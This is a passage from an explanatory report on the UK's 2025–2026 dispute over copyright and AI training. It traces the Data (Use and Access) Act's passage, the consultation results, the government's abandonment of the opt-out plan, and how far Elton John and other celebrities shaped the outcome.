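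Kidron resented this, since the measures for bereaved parents had come from an earlier campaign of hers. According to Westminster Brief's transcript, she told the House that the Commons could accept her amendment, offer something else or "collapse the Bill", and that she would accept whatever it did and not press the case again. The Bill was therefore in danger only if the government chose to reject her amendment and offer no alternative. Lord Russell of Liverpool added that long disputes were hardly new, since 14 Bills that started in the Lords had gone back and forth between the Houses three times or more since 1997.

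Some of her supporters still gave way. Knight, who had voted with her on 19 May, now voted with the government. According to Hansard, he said that Parliament was "perilously close to losing an important Bill", which he thought Britain needed to keep personal data flowing from the European Union, that it was time to listen to the elected House, and that ministers had made "some modest movement". He still thought they had handled the whole matter "appallingly".

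Lord Brennan of Canton had voted with Kidron on 19 May and 2 June, but this time he did not vote. He agreed with her arguments, but after 23 years as an MP he could not vote to send back something the Commons had clearly rejected, particularly an amendment he considered too weak to do the job. He was more worried about the talks that major record labels were reportedly holding with AI music companies such as Suno. He expected the labels to take shares in these companies and exclude songwriters from the negotiations, which no disclosure rule would prevent.

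Dobbs mocked the government's shrinking vote in the Lords, comparing it to Napoleon's retreat from Moscow, and suggested that John might write a song about the affair. The government's vote had slipped from 125 on 12 May to 116 on 2 June, then held at 116 on 4 June. But fewer peers were willing to keep backing Kidron, whose support fell much faster, from 289 to 242 and then to 221. The number of Labour peers voting with her fell from 18 to seven to five. She still won comfortably, inflicting the government's fifth defeat in the Lords on the issue since January.

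On the same night, John issued a statement for an award from the music magazine Billboard. He called the matter existential for the music industry, which was as strong as anything he had said about it on television, but his tone was more conciliatory. "We are not anti AI," he said. He had made much the same point on 18 May, but few people noticed it next to the insults.

### 8 to 19 June: how it ended

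On 8 June, three weeks after John had insulted him on *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg*, Kyle said on the same programme that he had "mistakenly" named a preferred option. This went further than his statement in the Commons, where he had regretted the impression the preference had given to "some". But he was still discussing how he had run the consultation, and he did not announce a new policy.

On 10 June MPs rejected Amendment 49F a second time, but the government did not let the Bill fall. Westminster Brief reported that Bryant's motion offered its own amendments to replace Kidron's. They put into law the concessions Jones had already described, with no draft Bill and no duty on AI companies. All 300 Labour MPs who took part voted for them. Another 101 did not vote, but some of those would have been away or on ministerial business, so the number is a poor measure of how many disagreed.

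The Lords considered the offer on 11 June. In a motion published by UK Parliament, Jones asked them to drop 49F and accept the Commons amendments. Viscount Camrose, for the Conservatives, expressed deep disappointment and complained that ministers had never properly engaged with Kidron's concerns. But he also said, according to UK Parliament's record, that the delay was hurting businesses far removed from AI and copyright. Peers accepted the government's text that day, and the Bill became the Data (Use and Access) Act on 19 June.

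The Act gave ministers three duties on copyright and AI. They had to make a progress statement to Parliament within six months, by mid-December 2025 (Vaz, 2025, a Labour MP's summary). Within nine months, by mid-March 2026, they had to publish an economic impact assessment of all four options from the consultation and a report on the use of copyright works in developing AI, including overseas training and enforcement. *UK Data Use and Access Bill copyright clauses finally agreed* (Hogan Lovells, 2025) also notes the deadline for the assessment. The Act did not require AI companies to disclose anything and set no date for legislation. When an MP had asked Bryant on 3 June for a timetable, he had answered, "'As soon as possible', I am afraid."

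## The end of the opt-out plan and the part celebrities played, June 2025 to December 2026

The Data (Use and Access) Act required ministers to assess the opt-out but left them free to adopt it. On 18 March 2026, ten months after John's interview, ministers announced that they no longer preferred it, but they did not choose an alternative. In December 2026 AI companies still had no duty under UK law to tell artists which works they had used.

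### The human-rights letter and a new minister

Starmer moved Kyle to the business department in a reshuffle in early September 2025, before Kyle had published the report he had promised. Liz Kendall replaced him as Technology Secretary, and Bryant also left his post.

Later that month John signed the open letter accusing the government of failing to defend artists' human rights. The campaigners released it just before Donald Trump's state visit, when ministers hoped to agree a technology deal with the United States. Not all the signatories were artists. CEPIC's *UK Creators Demand Prime Minister Recognise Creators’ Human Rights And Protect Copyright* (2025), a statement on the website of an association of picture agencies, lists Getty Images, the publisher Pan Macmillan and UK Music among them. The signatories asked Starmer to justify his failure to enforce their rights and to explain why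 his government had blocked Kidron's amendments.

In a statement issued with the letter, John asked for transparency and "an artist's full permission". He also said that "what is being waved through" would let technology companies steal an artist's life's work. But no copyright exception was going through Parliament, and the Act had not changed copyright law. He had a better case on transparency, since ministers had defeated every attempt to require it.

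Kidron complained that ministers had "packed" their working groups with American interests and then "left the building". The working group for MPs and peers that Kyle and Bryant had promised had not yet met. It met in October and November. Four groups of technical experts met between 24 November and 4 December, half a year after Kyle announced them.

### The consultation results

Those dates come from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025), which Kendall published on 15 December to meet the Act's six-month deadline. The statement also gave the first figures from the consultation, but only for people who used the online form. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) later added the preferences that officials could find in 1,410 emails.

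| Option | Online responses | With emails added |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| No change | 7% | 10% |
| Exception with opt-out | 3% | 3% |
| Exception without opt-out | 0.5% | Lowest of the four |

Newspapers and broadcasters mostly reported the online figures. Nichol's story for the radio station LBC, *Only 3% back government's AI copyright proposal in major setback for ministers*, reported that 95% wanted either stronger copyright with licensing in all cases or no change. Including the emails lowers the total to 91%, partly because some stated no preference.

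These figures do not measure public opinion, because the respondents chose to take part. Most were creators or other rights holders, who had the most to lose. Over 3,000 responses followed templates circulated by campaigning organisations and individuals, and the government counted each one separately. About 80 officials read all 11,520 responses by hand, because ministers had promised not to use AI for the job.

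Even several of the AI developers the opt-out was meant to attract opposed it, because they expected so many owners to opt out that the exception would be of little use. OpenAI feared having to check for new opt-outs before every training run, then remove those works and train again. The Startup Coalition, which represents young British technology companies, wanted an exception with no opt-out at all. But Google supported a modified version, and the trade association techUK said some of its members regarded the opt-out as the "minimum bar necessary" to keep Britain competitive.

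### How ministers gave up the opt-out

Kendall and the Culture Secretary, Lisa Nandy, appeared before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in January 2026. According to *‘Workable’ AI copyright solutions lacking amidst UK policy ‘reset’*, a report of the session by the law firm Pinsent Masons, Nandy said it had been a "mistake" to state a preference and that the government had not fully understood the difficulties beforehand. She said there was no workable opt-out available.

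Oliver Ilott, a senior official in Kendall's department, explained why. He said a difficult opt-out would burden small rights holders, while a very easy one would leave developers with almost nothing to train on. He also gave the example of a blogger who quotes a paragraph from a novel in a review. The novelist may have opted out, but nothing in the blog's data marks where the quotation begins and ends, so a developer cannot tell which words to exclude.

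The Lords committee published its conclusions on 6 March. It rejected the opt-out and called for a legal duty on developers to disclose their training material in detail (DLA Piper, 2026).

Twelve days later Kendall issued a written statement, UK Parliament's *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026). "We have listened," she wrote, and confirmed that the government "no longer has a preferred option". She said most of the creative industries had overwhelmingly rejected the opt-out. In the accompanying report, ministers admitted that they could not tell how much investment the opt-out would bring, since many developers might keep training abroad anyway, as Kidron had argued a year earlier.

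Ministers did not adopt the most popular option either. They agreed that developers needed licences to train in Britain, as existing law required, but refused to extend UK copyright law to models trained overseas because they feared that companies would withhold models from Britain or release them late. That left the question of overseas training to the courts, where Getty Images had lost its main remaining copyright claim against Stability AI in November 2025. The High Court accepted that a model trained abroad could in principle be an infringing copy, but only if it contained or reproduced a protected work. It found no evidence that Stability's did. The case was under appeal when the government reported.

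On one smaller question, ministers came close to John's view that creative work comes from people. They proposed abolishing the copyright that British law gives to works with no human author, while keeping it for work that people make with AI's help.

### Reactions to the March statement

Tom Kiehl of UK Music, who had backed John the previous May, spoke of "a major victory", according to Engadget's *UK reverses course on AI copyright position after backlash*. The article repeated the earlier mistake of confusing the opt-out with the Data Bill, which had become law nine months before.

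Andrea Czapary Martin, chief executive of PRS for Music, which collects royalties for songwriters, welcomed the end of plans "to weaken copyright law for the sole benefit of US tech giants", according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. Small British developers had also asked for an exception, so the word "sole" is hard to justify. Antony Walker, deputy chief executive of techUK, objected that developers still could not train AI on copyright material without permission, which he argued would push training to the United States.

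Dinenage, chair of the Commons culture committee, was less pleased than the music industry. She told ALCS, a society that collects payments for authors, in September that "we are no further forward than we were two years ago" (*Dame Caroline Dinenage MP*, 2026).

### What the artists did not win

Disclosure had more support in the consultation than almost anything else, and the law firm Wiggin noted that over 90% of respondents wanted developers to reveal what they trained on. In January Nandy had indicated that the government would legislate on disclosure, but by March ministers were offering only to develop "best practice" with industry, which might inform "any future potential legislation". They would also review the tools that let creators control their work online and set up a working group on licensing for independent artists.

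Artists could still refuse permission for AI training in Britain, but they had no right to find out whether a company had used their work without it.

On 15 May 2026 the government told the Lords committee that it had no current plans to amend copyright law, according to Berry Smith's *Report on AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries*. The committee's chair, Baroness Keeley, was pleased that ministers had confirmed they no longer preferred the opt-out plan, which Wired-Gov's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026) quotes her as calling "unworkable". She raised the issue again in August, when *Why Andy Burnham needs to offer the music industry protections against AI* (Keeley, 2026) urged the new Prime Minister, who had taken over in July, to read her committee's conclusions.

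Edward Phelan, a member of the public, had meanwhile started a petition for a legal duty very like the one Kidron had wanted. The government replied on 27 August, as it does to petitions with 10,000 signatures (Phelan, *Protect creators' rights*). Ministers said their review would help them decide whether there was "an appropriate role for government". They said they would consider a disclosure duty as part of the review, but gave no date. The petition had 10,463 signatures, far short of the 100,000 needed for MPs to consider a debate.

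The reply came from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science & Trade, which the new government created when it reorganised Whitehall. In January the technology and culture departments had led the work together, according to UK Parliament. By September the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, was writing from the Cabinet Office, as the letterhead of Narayan (2026) shows. So on 13 October Dinenage wrote to Ian Murray, the minister for creative industries, to ask which minister and department were now in charge. She also asked when the government would begin the consultation Kendall had promised for the summer on digital replicas, which are AI imitations of a person's voice or likeness. She requested answers by 30 October, but Murray does not appear to have published any by early December.

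By then, John had turned to the Australian government. It had ruled out a text and data mining exception in October 2025, but leaked slides later showed officials considering an opt-out. In a recorded message to the Aria music awards in Sydney on 18 November 2026, he told Australian ministers that they had "a duty to protect Australian artists and their work". The passages quoted in *Elton John urges Australia to protect artists from AI* (Stan, 2026) contain no insults. The article also reported that he was backing a campaign called Not AI's To Take, whose other supporters include News Corp and Guardian Australia.

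### Did the celebrities change the policy?

Ministers had begun to retreat before John's television interview on 18 May 2025, so the interview cannot have prompted their first moves. They promised the copyright report on 7 May, and by 14 May a source close to Kyle had told *The Observer* that Kyle no longer preferred the opt-out. Two Commons select committees had been involved even earlier, and Kyle and Nandy (2025) wrote to their chairs on 21 March to thank them for a joint submission to the consultation. Celebrities might still have contributed in other ways, since McCartney and John had both spoken out before the interview and more than 1,000 musicians had released their silent album.

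Kyle's regrets, the working groups and the shorter reporting deadline all followed the interview within about a fortnight. But the Lords had defeated the government again the day after the broadcast, and Kyle made his speech in reply to that vote. He was also under pressure from Dinenage's committee, whose *Letter from Dame Caroline Dinenage MP*, dated 28 May 2025, questioned his justification for the proposals. The shorter deadline was an offer to peers who were about to vote again. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal*, attributes the March 2026 deadline to the compromise between the two Houses.

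The Lords votes better explain why ministers had to report by March than what they decided, because the Act would have allowed Kendall to recommend the opt-out. By then she knew that creators hated it, that many AI companies wanted something else and that her officials could not make it work. Those reasons probably explain the decision without John's influence.

Trade bodies and unions also did much of the organising behind what the public saw as a celebrity campaign. They answered the consultation in detail and lobbied ministers throughout. Newspapers had their own copyrights to protect, and many of them printed the same "Make It Fair" front page on the day the consultation closed. When John and other stars published their human-rights letter, the contact address for journalists belonged to the News Media Association, the newspapers' trade body. Musicians drew attention to demands that these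 organisations had worked out, so nobody can neatly separate the two groups' influence.

There is some evidence that the celebrities had influence. Kyle, Wishart and peers including Dobbs and Watson mentioned John in Parliament within four days of the interview. In January 2026 Nandy defended help for small artists by saying that "your Ed Sheerans start somewhere". Dinenage still named John and McCartney in September, although her point was that concern went well beyond "star name critics". These mentions show that politicians noticed the celebrities, but John is unlikely to have converted Dobbs, whose party had already decided to back Kidron, or Watson, who chaired UK Music.

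Journalists gave the stars more credit. Nichol wrote that John and Dua Lipa had "spearheaded" the campaign. *Government moves to ditch opt out AI plan*, in the music trade magazine Headliner, attributed the decision to an industry outcry that included McCartney, Lipa and John. Seven months later, International Business Times UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) described the opt-out in a headline as something "Britain Scrapped After Paul McCartney and Elton John Fought It". The picture underneath shows John with his husband, David Furnish, and Starmer, and the caption credits all three with helping to lead the protest, although Starmer was the Prime Minister it was directed against. Such articles are good evidence of how people remember the dispute but weaker evidence of John's influence, because editors have reason to put a famous singer in a copyright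 story whatever he contributed.

Researchers have sometimes measured a celebrity's political effect. The economists Craig Garthwaite and Timothy Moore studied Oprah Winfrey's endorsement of Barack Obama in the 2008 Democratic primaries by comparing his results in American counties where her magazine and book recommendations sold well with those where they did not. They estimated in 2013 that she had brought him about a million votes. Their method depended on some places being more exposed to Winfrey than others. Kyle and Kendall each made one decision, under pressure in the same direction from John, the Lords and the consultation, so no similar comparison can isolate John's effect. Winfrey was also asking voters to choose a candidate, a simpler request than asking ministers to rewrite a policy.

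The celebrities' most likely effect was to make the opt-out embarrassing for Labour, and John was especially useful because he had campaigned for the party. They also kept a technical subject in the news while Kidron repeatedly went back to the Lords, but neither effect was enough to win her what she wanted.

### Did they distort the debate?

John's insults made it easy for ministers to complain about the tone of the debate, and his own allies Watson and Knight disapproved of them. There is little sign that the insults hurt the artists' cause, since Kyle conceded more in the three weeks after John called him a moron than in the months before.

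A more serious worry is that rich musicians may want different things from poor ones. A star whose songs belong to a large catalogue can expect a share of whatever AI companies pay for it. The Creators' Rights Alliance told the consultation that few licensing deals had benefited individual creators and that the sums were very small, and the Association of Independent Music said that only "very few smaller AI developers" had approached independent labels. Defending the principle that AI companies need permission does little for artists they don't approach. Some smaller businesses fared better, as 39% of the Independent Publishers' Guild's members had licensed work to AI companies or were discussing it.

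On the opt-out itself, John represented less famous artists fairly. Many individuals sent the government a template response arguing that the opt-out would "disproportionately harm small creators" because they were the least likely to reserve their rights. John had told Kuenssberg nearly the same thing, though less precisely and more brashly.

The celebrity campaign offered much less to people who wanted looser copyright law for reasons unrelated to making songs. Researchers at the University of Glasgow told the government that the existing exception for non-commercial research did not cover the whole life of an AI system. The BioIndustry Association, three-quarters of whose members are small or medium-sized businesses, reported that datasets were hard to access and their terms of use uncertain. Neither concern fits a story about Silicon Valley robbing young musicians. The largest AI companies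 could speak for themselves, and Kidron thought ministers listened to them far too much. But university laboratories and small biotechnology companies lacked OpenAI's access to ministers and John's access to Sunday morning television.
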